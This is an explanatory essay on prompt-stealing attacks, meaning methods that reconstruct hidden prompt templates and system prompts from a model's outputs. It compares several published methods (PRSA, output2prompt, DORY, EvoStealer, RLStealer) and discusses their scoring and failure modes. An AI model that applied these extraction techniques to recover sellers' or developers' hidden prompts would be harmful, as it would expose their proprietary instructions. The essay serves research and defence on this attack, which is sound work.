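This score, similarity to the example output, also favors prompts that are too specific. A prompt that says "smartphone" already produces a phone advertisement when the input is "Mobile Phone". Replacing "smartphone" with a slot for the product can hardly improve the score. The benefit would appear only with another product, such as a laptop or a kettle, for which the outsider has no output to compare.

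The score can still help detect when masking a word damages the prompt. If PRSA masks "smartphone", the model can take the product from the input and the output hardly changes, but if it masks "emoji", nothing in the input replaces the word, so the emoji may disappear from the output and the score should fall. The search therefore tests whether the input can supply what the mask removed, which is a reasonable way to guess whether a word came from the input. Most of the generality, though, comes from the list of similar words and the rule that at least one of them must be masked.

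The check fails when the model can guess the masked word from the rest of the sentence, or when the word specifies something the model would do anyway. In both cases, masking the word appears to make no difference on the example, even if the word was part of the hidden prompt.

Yang and colleagues' tests of the 60% limit suggest that the score doesn't detect all the damage that masking causes. Performance was best when PRSA could mask up to 60% or 70% of the candidates, and it fell noticeably above 70%. They explain that masking too many words harms the prompt's meaning. But a higher limit allows longer masks without requiring them, so if the score on the example reliably detected harmful masks, the search would have rejected them and kept a shorter one.

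Chance may also affect which mask is chosen when several are about equally good. The target model runs at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its word choices, so two runs of the same masked prompt can get different scores.

### Where masking goes wrong

The phone template suits this method unusually well because it has one slot and the input is the name of a familiar product. The preprint's other examples are messier. One hidden prompt was for writing outreach emails to companies in any [Industry], and the example industry was IT. PRSA's version contains the phrase "a formal email {} a potential partner {} industry" and later refers to the advantages of "partnering {} them". At least two of these placeholders seem to have replaced prepositions, "to" and "with".

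The software may have confused IT with the pronoun "it", which word2vec might well place near other small grammatical words. That would explain only part of the problem, because a prompt for an essay on Irish music also appears to have lost "and" several times and "is" once. The damage is probably slight, because a language model can follow a prompt despite a missing preposition. This is presumably why the score on the example did not prevent these masks. But a person who opened the template would not know which gaps to fill.

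Instructions that resemble the input are a more serious problem. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, analysed 2,163 templates from open-source applications. One makes the model a music recommendation system that suggests songs for {user_requirement}, and one possible input is "light music for bedtime". Suppose an outsider recovers this template almost perfectly, as "You are a music recommendation system. Suggest gentle songs for bedtime." The words "music" and "bedtime" both match nouns in the input exactly, so both go to the top of the list, probably followed by "songs", even though the original template contains "music" but not "bedtime".

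Masking "music" would do no visible harm on the example, because the input mentions music too. But if a later user asked only for something to suit a rainy Sunday, the "{} recommendation system" could suggest films. Yang and colleagues recognise that this kind of overlap is why language models confuse instructions with input. Their pruning phase has the same weakness, because word similarity measures what a word is about, not whether the prompt's author or the user wrote it.

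A long input makes the list less selective. One template in *From Prompts to Templates* has a slot for a block of technical documentation, which may contain hundreds of nouns. A word in the recovered prompt becomes a candidate if it resembles any one of them, so the list might include most of the instructions' important words.

Conversely, the restriction to nouns lets some input content through. A PromptBase listing mentioned earlier has a slot called [output_preference]. If the seller had filled it with "short and formal", the tagger would find no nouns there. The recovered prompt would then tell the model to be short and formal every time, although the buyer was supposed to choose the style.

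Templates with several slots are another difficulty because PRSA doesn't name its placeholders. One hidden prompt in the preprint asks for five historical adventures based on [Adventure Description] and [Historical Periods of Interest], and the example was about Maya ruins. The recovered prompt has four placeholders for these two fields. The first follows "with a special emphasis on" and clearly stands for a subject, but another comes just before "glimpses into the society" and probably replaced an adjective or something unimportant.

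Yang and colleagues accept this mismatch and rely on the model to work out which input goes where, so the outsider doesn't need to know the template's fields in advance. This may work when the inputs are "sailing voyages" and "the Viking age", since only one of those is a period. The model would have less information for telling apart two inputs of the same kind, such as a source language and a target language. When a listing names the slots, an outsider would do better to use those names.

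### Details that came from the output

Pruning compares the recovered prompt only with the input, so it can't directly detect details that the model made up when it wrote the example output. Yang and colleagues give a sample of phone copy that includes the phrases "crisp camera" and "battery for days". A recovered prompt that included these details would be wrong for a kettle. Word2vec might catch "camera" and "battery" because they are related to phones, but it would probably miss a joke or a closing question, which need not be.

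PRSA could not solve this by adding the output's nouns to the comparison, because the output also contains traces of the hidden instructions. A mask that removed everything resembling the output would therefore remove most of the prompt.

DORY, a method described by Tan and colleagues, tries to separate the example's content from the prompt's instructions using the model's uncertainty about each word of the output. It drafts a prompt, has a language model pick the output's key sentence, and extracts the words in that sentence that had low uncertainty. It also compares the keywords of the example output with those of the output that the draft prompt produces, to identify words that are probably noise. Relying on uncertainty is plausible, since a word that the prompt specified should be more predictable than one that it did not.

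In the Catholic priest example, DORY chose a sentence telling the user to confess "with a contrite heart and a sincere desire for forgiveness". Its keywords included "sins" and "desire", but also "ite", the end of "contrite", and "a" and "with", small grammatical words that are predictable whatever the prompt. T-GPS, the researchers' own method, copied the contrite heart and the sincere desire into its recovered prompt, where they don't belong.

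DORY's recovered prompts scored 0.184 on METEOR, compared with 0.157 for simply asking. But DORY needs the probability of each word in the output, which a marketplace listing doesn't provide. Even with those probabilities, the model's confidence could not show where a slot is, because the words "Mobile Phone" are in the text the model receives and it can predict them as confidently as anything the seller wrote.

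Tan and colleagues' experiments don't show whether pruning helps with prompts shared on social networks. They excluded prompts with placeholders because they reasoned that an outsider would usually need the specific input words to reconstruct them. Their account of PRSA covers only its first phase, the search for category factors. Pruning also needs a separate input, which their outsider doesn't see. The low scores they report for PRSA are therefore evidence about the first phase.

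### Asking a model for the template

Language models can now do much of this work without word2vec. The AI company Anthropic has offered an experimental tool (version dated April 2025) that turns a finished prompt into a template. Anthropic's *Templatize a prompt* gives the example "Translate hello to German", with a system prompt that makes the model an English-to-German translator. The tool replaces "hello" with a slot for the word to translate and "German" with a slot for the target language. It also puts the language slot into the system prompt so that the two texts stay consistent. It returns the original values separately.

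This deals with several of PRSA's problems. The slots have names, each one replaces something a user might want to change, and no prepositions are missing. But the tool had to guess that German was variable, even though the system prompt described a translator who always works into German. It also left "English" fixed, which a user might want to change too, and made the translator "professional", which nobody had asked for. Anthropic's page gives no figures for how often the tool chooses the right slots.

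There may not always be one right place to put the slots. Anthropic advises developers to use templates when they expect to repeat part of a prompt in another call, so where the slots go depends on what the developer plans to do. An outsider can place them to suit their own plans rather than the seller's. If the hidden prompt only ever translated into German, a version with a slot for the language would still do that job. But some of the other instructions may suit only German, such as a rule about when to use the formal "Sie", and would no longer make sense when someone enters "Japanese".

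Another option is to leave the example's subject in the recovered prompt and have a language model rewrite the prompt for each new use. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces Prometheus, a method that recovers a prompt from a single sample picture. To test whether the prompts were reusable, the researchers had a language model replace the subject of each one. Prometheus did better than the other methods on all their measures, which compared both the pictures and the prompts.

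A rewrite of this kind could fix the smartphone draft more thoroughly than a mask. A model adapting it for kettles would probably drop the appeal to people upgrading their mobile technology, because the phrase makes no sense for a kettle. It would have more trouble with details that make sense for both products, such as "high-end". Content may also be harder to separate in text than in images. A picture's subject is often easy to distinguish from its style, whereas an advertisement's tone and arguments depend partly on what it sells.

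Some text prompts separate just as easily. *StyleRec* (2025) is a collection of test cases for recovering prompts that change a text's writing style. In this kind of task, the outsider can compare the original sentence with the rewritten one. The subject comes from the original, and the prompt causes most of the differences. An instruction such as "make this sound like a sea shanty" contains nothing from the sentence it applies to, so there may be no input content to remove.

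It is still uncertain how well current models recover an advertising template from one pair. The most obvious test would be to ask a model to turn the phone example into a reusable template with named slots, then run the template on laptops and kettles. Published tests tend to measure something else. Naphade and colleagues, for instance, included a task in which the model had to write a prompt that would produce "this exact text", and scored the prompt by comparing its output with the original. Replacing "Mobile Phone" with a slot would not raise a model's score on such a test and might lower it.

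A current model would probably put the slot in the right place for the phone template, since Anthropic's tool could already do something similar in 2025. But it would still have to guess whether the hidden prompt had asked for details in the output such as the closing question or the jokes. In other recent research, the outsider has more evidence. *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing* (2025) extracts image templates from several samples, and *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the hidden instructions and files of AI agents from a median of 32 chosen tasks.

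## How much do additional examples help?

PRSA failed to copy most of the marketplace prompts in its tests. It may have missed evidence in the example, in which case better methods should succeed. Or one example may contain too little evidence, in which case an outsider with two or three examples should do much better, even with existing methods.

### A second pair for the phone template

Suppose the seller of the advertising template adds a second example, with "Laptop" as the input and a laptop advertisement as the output. After the phone advertisement alone, the general template had a probability of 38% and the phone-specific prompt had 58%. But the phone-specific prompt mentions phone cameras and people upgrading their phones, so it is very unlikely to produce a laptop advertisement. For the table, we assume it is a thousand times less likely to do so than the general template. We give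 the verbatim prompt the same penalty, though its penalty should be larger because it can only copy out the phone advertisement.

| Candidate | Weight after the phone pair | Likelihood of the laptop advertisement | Weight after both pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General template | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99.84% |
| Phone-specific prompt | 150 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.15% |
| Verbatim prompt | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

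The priors now matter much less. Under the social-network priors, the phone-specific prompt had a probability of 96% after one pair, but adding the laptop pair would raise the general template's probability to about 97%.

A laptop is not the best second input, though, because it has a lot in common with a phone. A fourth candidate prompt could be a template for any [device] with an instruction to praise the battery. If the model mentions the battery in half of phone and laptop advertisements without being asked, each pair that mentions it doubles the odds in favour of that instruction. A kettle advertisement that doesn't mention a battery would rule the instruction out.

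The calculation also starts with the right prompt among its candidates, whereas an outsider has to think of it first. Evidence only helps to choose between the prompts that a method proposes, so a poor method could fail even with plenty of pairs. Li and Klabjan note that prompt optimisation methods, which have a different goal, typically use more than 50 input-output pairs.

### New outputs for the same input

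An outsider might instead get several outputs for "Mobile Phone". Comparing them helps identify details the model added by chance. If the joke about chargers appears in the first advertisement but not in the next four, it probably didn't come from an instruction in the template.

The formula for a single detail extends easily to this case. As before, a is the probability that a prompt of this kind asks for the detail, and b is the probability that the model includes it unprompted. If all n outputs contain the detail, the odds that the prompt asked for it are

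a / ((1 − a) · bⁿ)

If a is 5% and b is 50%, as in the battery example, the probability is about 10% after one advertisement and 63% after five. A single advertisement that didn't mention the battery would reduce the probability to zero, assuming that the model always obeys an explicit request.

No number of these outputs can reveal the slot. On average, n outputs favour the true prompt q₁ over a rival q₂ by

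n · D(q₁ ‖ q₂)

where D is the KL divergence between the two prompts' distributions over whole outputs. For two prompts that differ by a synonym, D may be tiny, but enough outputs would eventually tell them apart. For a filled template and a fixed prompt with the same words, D is exactly zero, and a million phone advertisements would add nothing. The outsider needs an advertisement for something else.

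This distinction matters for interpreting experiments on text, because many of their "additional examples" are new outputs for the same prompt with nothing changed.

### Reverse Prompt Engineering with one answer and with five

Li and Klabjan tested several versions of a method that asks GPT-3.5 to infer a prompt. In the simplest version, GPT-3.5 infers the prompt from one answer. When that answer was about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 included "customer service", "data analytics" and "cybersecurity" in the recovered prompt, although none of them was in the original prompt. Li and Klabjan suggest that a model with only one answer gives too much weight to that answer's details.

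They then gave GPT-3.5 five answers to the same prompt and told it that the answers had a common source. The recovered prompt no longer mentioned customer service or data analytics, and it now included "two", "AI" and "missions", which were in the original. The battery calculation would predict this, since five answers are unlikely to share the same accidental details.

A third version has GPT-3.5 propose five prompts and chooses the best, and the full method adds a search modelled on a genetic algorithm:

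1. GPT-3.5 reads the five answers and proposes five candidate prompts.
2. It runs each candidate and compares the new output with all five original answers. The comparison uses ROUGE-1, which counts the words that two texts share, in any order.
3. For each candidate, it lists the differences between the new output and the originals, summarises them, and revises the prompt accordingly.
4. It scores the revised prompts in the same way and keeps the best five of the ten.
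5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 five times and returns the prompt with the highest score.

The search makes 230 requests per prompt. A candidate's score is

s = (mean(S) + max(S)) / 2

where S is its set of five ROUGE-1 scores. Li and Klabjan included the maximum because a good prompt may produce something close to one original answer and unlike the others. Using the mean or the maximum alone gave worse results.

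The genetic version performed best on all three of Li and Klabjan's test sets, and choosing from five candidates was the best of the versions without repeated revision. Those versions all had the same five answers, so the ranking is as much evidence for better methods as for more examples. Comparing one answer with five, with a single candidate in each case, isolates the effect of the number of examples. The main evidence Li and Klabjan discuss for this comparison is the start-up prompt.

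Even with five answers, a prompt that copies one of them can outscore the hidden prompt. Suppose any two answers to the hidden prompt have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.5. The hidden prompt would then score a little over 0.5. A prompt that reproduces one of the five answers word for word would score 1 against that answer and 0.5 against the others, for a mean of 0.6, a maximum of 1 and a final score of 0.8. The search avoids this mainly because GPT-3.5 doesn't usually propose such prompts.

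In one case, the hidden prompt was to act as an ASCII artist, drawing whatever object the user named and writing nothing else. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, so the last four added no information. One drawing of a dog would have been more useful for inferring the prompt than those four. The recovered prompt was a request for "the following ASCII art of a cat" and included the drawing. Li and Klabjan present this as a success because output2prompt returned gibberish. The recovered prompt is at least readable, but a user who wanted a dog would have to rewrite it.

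Li and Klabjan also reused some recovered prompts. They recovered one from a marketing plan for an energy drink, changed the product, and generated plans for a smartphone for older people, financial software and toys for toddlers. Seven people compared each plan with one from a standard template and preferred the recovered prompt's plan in 19 of 21 judgements. They also preferred the video game designs from recovered prompts in 16 of 21 judgements and the song lyrics in 31 of 42.

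Each of these prompts came from a single reference text, so one example can evidently be enough to write a useful prompt. This is weaker evidence that one example is enough to copy a hidden prompt, because the prompts were compared with a standard template. The game design was for *Don't Starve* and one of the songs was Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer", which presumably never had a hidden prompt.

### output2prompt with more outputs

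Zhang and colleagues trained output2prompt, their T5-based inversion model, on 64 outputs per prompt, then tested it with different numbers of outputs. With two, its cosine similarity already exceeded the 93.5 out of 100 that logit-to-text achieved from probabilities. With 32, it also beat logit-to-text's BLEU score of 53.4. Going from 64 outputs to 256 raised its BLEU score by less than one point, from 56.8 to 57.7, while cosine similarity fell from 96.8 to 96.5.

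Output2prompt recovered 21% of prompts exactly from 64 outputs. The closest single-output comparison is a text-only T5 model that Morris and colleagues trained, which recovered none exactly. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently. Extra outputs seem to help a lot with recovering exact wording, but that is the goal that matters least to someone who wants a template.

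The outputs also have to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 1.5, which makes a model's word choices unusually random. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduced BLEU from 56.9 to 45.0, perhaps partly because the inversion model was trained on the more varied outputs. But when Ye and colleagues tested output2prompt on single outputs, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered BLEU from 29.6 to 24.5. Someone with 64 outputs can compare them to find and discount the oddities, which isn't possible with only one.

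A longer output can partly substitute for additional examples. Nazir and colleagues, whose PILS method reads token probabilities, recovered 24.3% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly from the first step of an output, 40.5% from 16 steps and 47.0% from 32. The gains shrink as the output gets longer, as they do when examples are added, but a long advertisement probably reveals more about its prompt than a short one.

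### How output2prompt recovers system prompts

For system prompts, the 64 outputs come from four user messages, each asking the application for 16 short items about itself. The system prompt stayed the same while the user's message changed, so the outputs can help separate the effects of the two. The sample is narrow, however, because none of the messages asks the application to do the task it was built for.

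Li and Klabjan's comparison on system prompts is the best indication of how much the number of outputs matters relative to the method. They used 100 role-playing prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the recovered prompts and the originals. The table shows how much higher their method scored with five outputs than output2prompt's system-prompt version.

| Outputs given to output2prompt | Li and Klabjan's lead |
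|---|---|
| Five chosen at random from the 64 | 20.4% |
| The same five that their own method used | 11.7% |
| All 64 | 8.1% |

When both methods get the same five outputs, the GPT-3.5-based method does much better than output2prompt, which uses T5. It still does better when output2prompt gets almost 13 times as many outputs. This is good evidence that the choice of method matters, although part of the gap may come from GPT-3.5 being a far more capable model than T5.

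If the percentages are relative, using all 64 outputs instead of a random five raised output2prompt's score by about 11%. Replacing the random five with the five from Li and Klabjan's method raised it by about 8%. Which outputs the model received therefore mattered almost as much as having 59 more. This is probably because most of the 64 are single sentences, such as one possible use for the application, whereas an ordinary answer is longer and shows how the system prompt affects responses.

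Ye and colleagues compared recovering system prompts from eight outputs, each answering a different query, with recovering user prompts from one output. GPT-4o judged 94.2% of the system prompts recovered by Inv²A likely to produce outputs similar to the originals', against 74.5% of the user prompts. BLEU was lower for system prompts, at 24.3 against 41.8 for user prompts. The system prompts were also longer and more complex, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more outputs. The results do suggest that several outputs can reveal a prompt's purpose without revealing its wording.

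### Image templates and new subjects

Research on image generation is closer to the phone-and-laptop case. A seller of an image template usually shows several pictures in one style, each with a different subject, so an outsider can see what changes and what stays the same.

*Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing* introduced EvoStealer, a method for inferring a prompt template from example images, and a benchmark called Prism. Prism has 50 templates, half easy and half hard, with nine images for each. Five of the nine show seen subjects, and a method can use these to infer the template. The other four show unseen subjects and test whether the recovered template still works with a new subject.

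EvoStealer uses a multimodal model, which can read text and images, to describe each sample picture in three parts: its subject, its "modifiers" (mostly words for style) and any supplementary details. The model uses these descriptions to write the first candidate templates. It then compares candidates, identifies what they share, alters the parts that differ, and combines the results into new candidates. EvoStealer tests each one by generating an image, and derives the final template from features that the candidates have in common. A detail that appears in only one picture, such as a cat's whiskers, should therefore be left out of the final template.

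The paper reports that these templates work well on other subjects and that EvoStealer beats earlier methods by more than 10% on average. Lost generality is the gap between a template's scores on seen and unseen subjects. A method could beat the others on both and still score much lower on unseen subjects, so a lead over other methods doesn't show how much generality is lost.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (Zou, 2025) presents RLStealer, which trains a small neural network to choose how to edit one description instead of evolving a population of candidates. Two of the network's four possible edits keep what a pair of descriptions has in common. Zou trained it on the seen images of 20 Prism templates and reports leading results at under 13% of the cost of existing methods.

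RLStealer's reward for a good edit has three parts. The first, which makes up 40% of the total, is

r₁ = (1/m) · Σᵢ sim(tᵢ, wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is one of the m sample images, tᵢ is the recovered template with that image's subject in the slot, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Another 40% comes from comparing an image generated for one randomly chosen subject with the sample. The remaining 20% comes from similarity to the true template, which is known during training.

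The first part penalises content left over from a single example, which Li and Klabjan's score could not do. A template that still mentioned whiskers might match the picture of the cat very well, but it would lose points on the pictures of a train and a teapot because each example has a different subject.

Zou reports that RLStealer generalises to templates it did not see in training. Whether each recovered template works on new subjects is a separate question.

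Zou also argues that methods that work from a single image transfer poorly to new subjects. Prometheus, the single-image method in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, is a possible counterexample, since its recovered prompts were the most reusable in the paper's own tests. But the main alternatives the paper discusses also work from one image, so this result doesn't show that more images wouldn't help. Like PRSA, Prometheus makes up for having only one example by using knowledge of what prompts usually contain, in this case a large collection of style words from other people's prompts.

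### From images to text

RLStealer's reward has a direct equivalent for text. An outsider with several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) could score a recovered prompt by

(1/n) · Σᵢ M(F(p̂, xᵢ), yᵢ)

This score is close to Yang and colleagues' measure of generality, which an outsider with one pair can't compute. With a phone pair and a laptop pair, the verbatim prompt would score full marks on the phone and very low on the laptop. The same score would improve PRSA's pruning phase, because replacing "smartphone" with a slot would now raise it.

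Finding the slot is harder in text than in these image experiments. EvoStealer and RLStealer assume that a template combines a fixed style with a changing subject. A text template may have several slots, or an input that affects the whole output. For example, advertisements for a funeral plan and a phone might differ in tone, length and argument. An outsider who kept only what the two advertisements shared could discard an instruction to match the tone to the product. If two slots both change between examples, it may also be unclear which input caused which difference.

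Text researchers have generally kept the number of examples fixed instead of varying the inputs. *PTP*, from July 2026, uses one output per prompt and counts this as an advantage over output2prompt's 64. Its results show how much a method can get from one response when the prompt is short, but they can't show what a second input would add. Researchers could measure this by buying templates and giving the same method one pair, two pairs with different inputs, and two outputs for the same input. They would then test each recovered prompt on a product that appeared in none of the examples.

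Even a large set of examples can miss an instruction if none of them triggers it. Zhang and colleagues describe a system prompt that makes the model act as a historical analyst until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futuristic technologist. They acknowledge that output2prompt would recover only the historian role unless someone knew the keyword. The advertising template's safety warning would be easier to find, because toys are an ordinary product to advertise and a single toy advertisement might reveal it.

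## What counts as a successful copy, and why published results disagree

PRSA copied about 39% of the marketplace prompts that Yang and colleagues bought. When Tan and colleagues tried the same method on prompts that people had shared online, it did only slightly better than a plain request. Both results can be right, because the two teams tested different kinds of prompt and defined success differently.

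### How the marketplace test scores a copy

Yang and colleagues run the hidden prompt and the recovered prompt three times each on the same input. This gives nine pairs of outputs, with one output from each prompt, and the researchers measure how similar the two texts in each pair are. They also measure how similar the hidden prompt's three outputs are to one another. The score is essentially a ratio:

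score = (average similarity between the two prompts' outputs) / (average similarity among the hidden prompt's own outputs)

Suppose the hidden template's laptop advertisements have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the recovered prompt's advertisements have an average similarity of 0.6 to the template's. The score is then 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Dividing is fairer to reconstructions of creative prompts, whose outputs vary from run to run even when the prompt is exactly right.

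The researchers repeat this on a second input, so each score rests on 18 comparisons. They calculate three scores:

- *Meaning* is the cosine similarity of the outputs' embeddings.
- *Syntax* comes from FastKASSIM, a program that matches up the most similar grammatical structures in two texts.
- *Structure* is the reciprocal of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

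A recovered prompt counts as a successful copy if it scores at least 0.75 for meaning, 0.75 for syntax and 0.9 for structure. The researchers chose these thresholds to match labels that experts and ChatGPT had given to outputs, marking them as consistent or inconsistent with the originals. ChatGPT did most of the labelling, and the thresholds reproduced 98.2% of all the labels. A successful copy is therefore roughly one whose outputs ChatGPT would call consistent with the hidden prompt's.

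The 31.7% success rate is probably sensitive to small changes in the thresholds, because PRSA's average scores on the prompts for GPT-3.5 were all close to them, at 0.76 for meaning, 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for structure.

The choice of embedding model matters for the same reason. When Yang and colleagues tried other embedding models, the ranking of the results stayed fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau above 0.70. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0.70 means about 85% of pairs kept their order. But the scores can shift even when the ranking doesn't, and a fixed threshold depends on the scores.

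### Similarity that comes from the subject

Two laptop advertisements resemble each other even when different prompts produced them. The outputs of a bare request to advertise [product] might therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to the hidden template's outputs. The request would then meet the threshold for meaning without containing any of the template's particular instructions, although it would still have to pass on syntax and structure.

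In the six categories that Yang and colleagues used to test pruning, a plain request scored 0.59 for meaning and PRSA scored 0.80, which covers about half of the distance from 0.59 to a perfect score. That is a substantial improvement, but the copies are less close than 0.80 suggests. Even 0.59 may be too low a baseline, because a plain request tends to leave the example's content in the prompt, and a bare template with its slot in the right place might score higher.

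A useful baseline does exist for the text of the prompts. The researchers measured how similar the prompts in their public collection were to the ones they had bought, to show that the collection wasn't full of near-copies. The table shows those figures beside the embedding similarity between the recovered and hidden prompts.

| Compared with the hidden prompt | Prompts for GPT-3.5 | Prompts for GPT-4 |
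|---|---|---|
| Public prompts from the collection | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| output2prompt | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| OPRO with one pair | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Classify, then reconstruct | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| PRSA | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Output2prompt's reconstructions were less similar to the hidden prompts than the public prompts were, even though the public prompts' writers had never seen the listings. The next two methods did only slightly better than the public prompts. PRSA did far better, which is good evidence that it learned something specific from each example.

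### Whether the test inputs were new

A test of generality needs held-out inputs. Yang and colleagues call their two inputs "test inputs" but do not say whether they excluded the example input shown on the listing. If one of them was that example, half of each score measures how well the recovered prompt reproduces an output the outsider already had.

The results suggest that the final test used at least one new input. OPRO searched for the prompt that scored highest on the example input, using the same three measures as the final test. It should have done well if the test had used only that input, but it succeeded with just 4.4% of the prompts for GPT-3.5. Pruning also raised the score for meaning by 0.12, and replacing "smartphone" with a slot would hardly help if the test input were still a mobile phone.

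Two inputs would be a small test even if both were new. The researchers varied the number from one to four and found that average scores were steady from two upwards. This supports the comparison between methods, because averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of chance. It doesn't show that two inputs are enough to judge whether a particular prompt is a good copy.

### What model and human judges add

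The table shows GPT-4's marks out of 10 for PRSA beside those for the best other method in each row.

| Dimension | PRSA, GPT-3.5 prompts | Best rival | PRSA, GPT-4 prompts | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.04 | 4.73 | 7.36 | 5.86 |
| Completeness | 7.10 | 4.32 | 7.58 | 5.83 |
| Semantics | 7.63 | 4.83 | 8.06 | 6.17 |
| Sentiment | 9.15 | 7.61 | 9.27 | 8.85 |
| Tone | 9.18 | 7.59 | 9.32 | 8.86 |

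On the GPT-4 prompts, nearly every method scores well on sentiment and tone, so these measures hardly separate them. PRSA leads clearly in the other three rows. But the same PRSA reconstructions get a mark of 7 for accuracy and a success rate of 31.7%, which give very different impressions of how well PRSA works.

Twenty volunteers scored similarity from 1 to 10 and rated PRSA highest. PRSA's ratings also varied less than its rivals'. The researchers shuffled the order of the outputs separately for each prompt. The comparison was well run, but it measured similarity rather than usefulness. A recovered prompt that produced a better advertisement than the hidden template would score lower for being different, even though a buyer would presumably be pleased with it.

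### The re-test on prompts from real users

Tan and colleagues suspected that earlier successes depended on easy prompts, because researchers had often tested their methods on academic datasets with questions such as "What are the three primary colors?" The prompts in three such datasets average 7, 14 and 23 words, while a collection of 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites averages 77. The prompts in that collection are also more practical, and many involve gaming, coding or essay writing.

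The researchers removed several kinds of prompt from this collection: attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, prompts of fewer than five words, prompts longer than their outputs, and prompts with placeholders. They drew 421 of the remaining 1,855 at random and generated a new output for each with GPT-3.5.

The methods tried were a plain request, PRSA and DORY. *DORY* (2024) reports that its uncertainty-based method outperformed earlier ones by about 10.82% in its tests.

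On METEOR, the prompts recovered by a plain request scored 0.157, DORY's scored 0.184 and PRSA's scored 0.207. The scores for the outputs were even closer, at 0.310, 0.318 and 0.323. PRSA's figures cover only the 259 prompts that a topic-modelling program could sort into six groups. PRSA scored 0.197 on the other 162 prompts, each of which the researchers treated as its own category. Knowing the category therefore made almost no difference, though the two sets of prompts may not have been equally difficult.

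The table compares this experiment with the marketplace test.

| | Marketplace test | Re-test on shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 360 from PromptBase | 421 without slots |
| What the outsider sees | Input, output and category | Output |
| Where categories come from | The marketplace | Automatic sorting by topic |
| Inputs used for testing | Two | None |
| Main evidence | Similar outputs, with thresholds | Shared words in prompts and outputs |

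The re-test can't measure the generality of templates because it contains none and never changes an input. Leaving them out matters because real users share templates. The real prompt that Tan and colleagues print as a sample asks for a marketing strategy for "(your business)", which is plainly a slot for the user to fill in.

Different measures don't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also compared prompts by embedding similarity. In the marketplace test, PRSA led the next best method by more than 0.2. In the re-test, PRSA and a plain request both scored 0.780. The teams used different embedding models, so 0.69 and 0.780 aren't directly comparable, but a change of embedding model shouldn't erase a lead that large.

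The category factors probably account for some of the disagreement. When Tan and colleagues used PRSA on the Catholic priest prompt, its factors included failing to mention local LGBTQ laws and lacking examples of evidence gathering. These factors describe flaws in particular drafts, evidently of other prompts, and don't help with a confession. The factors in the marketplace study are headings such as tone and structure, which fit almost any prompt. The re-test's version of PRSA also discarded factors between rounds, so the last few prompts dominated the final list, whereas the published algorithm keeps every factor it adds.

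Tan and colleagues blame the prompts, which vary so much in purpose and sentence structure that no list suits a whole group. They have some evidence from another public collection, Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, where PRSA's METEOR score fell from 0.186 to 0.164 when they added the 421 shared prompts to the material for learning factors. A marketplace category such as "email" may be a better guide to what a prompt specifies than a topic group formed by software.

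The 39% result is more relevant to an outsider at a marketplace. The re-test is a better guide for someone who finds an output on Reddit and has no input or reliable category.

### When measures disagree about the same prompt

In the re-test, the prompts recovered with a plain request scored lowest on METEOR but highest on BERTScore, with 0.860 compared with 0.857 for PRSA and 0.852 for T-GPS, the team's own search method. When T-GPS used GPT-4-turbo, it had the best METEOR score, 0.260, and the worst BERTScore, 0.842. Judged by BERTScore alone, every attempt to improve on a plain request would appear to have made the prompts slightly worse.

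These BERTScore differences are tiny, and the high scores do not mean the reconstructions were good. Almost any two English instructions contain tokens that match fairly well, so most of the scale goes unused.

The comedy routine about Putin is a good example. Its one-line reconstruction, which lost most of the instructions, scored as follows:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.020 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.016 |
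| METEOR | 0.052 |
| BERTScore | 0.881 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.892 |

Both high scores are above the average for every method in the re-test. Tan and colleagues present this as a conflict between exact wording and meaning, but the missing details, such as the five-minute length and the intended audience, are part of the prompt's meaning. The semantic scores are therefore too high here even as measures of meaning.

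METEOR is biased towards long reconstructions because it penalises missing words more heavily than surplus ones. This may partly explain why T-GPS, which keeps adding details from the output, scores well on it.

### Google's prompt recovery contest

A 2024 contest that Google supported on the data-science site Kaggle showed how far a weak measure can mislead. According to *LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), a competitor's summary in Chinese, the contest used more than 1,300 original texts, each paired with a version rewritten by Google's Gemma model. Contestants had to recover the instruction behind each rewrite from that single pair. For a hidden prompt and a guess with embeddings a and b, the score was

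(a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖))³

According to one contestant's notes, *01 Business Understanding*, the organisers cubed the cosine similarity to offset what they called the "generous score" that embeddings give to wrong answers. Cubing turns a cosine of 0.9 into 0.73 and a cosine of 0.7 into 0.34.

The cube didn't solve the problem. In *Solution Summary*, the same contestant reports scoring 0.63 by giving the same answer for every pair, a vague request to improve the text by "maintaining the original meaning but altering the tone". The contestant's language models, fine-tuned to read each pair, scored 0.62, and 0.60 at best when trained on public data. Adding the fixed sentence to the combined answers of several models raised the final score from 0.65 to 0.67.

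One team went further and used a genetic algorithm to find a string of words, not necessarily meaningful, with the highest average similarity to likely prompts. The team submitted this string for every item and finished 13th out of 2,175, according to its account in *Prompt Recovery Challenge*. The string would be useless for repeating what a hidden prompt did, such as turning an essay about trees into a sonnet.

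The same team sorted prompts into 13 clusters and found a separate string for each. Each string scored 1% to 8% better within its own cluster and 1% to 8% worse outside it. For a worthwhile gain, the team needed to identify the right cluster from the texts 60% of the time, but it managed only about 40%. An outsider at a marketplace has an advantage because the listing states the prompt's category.

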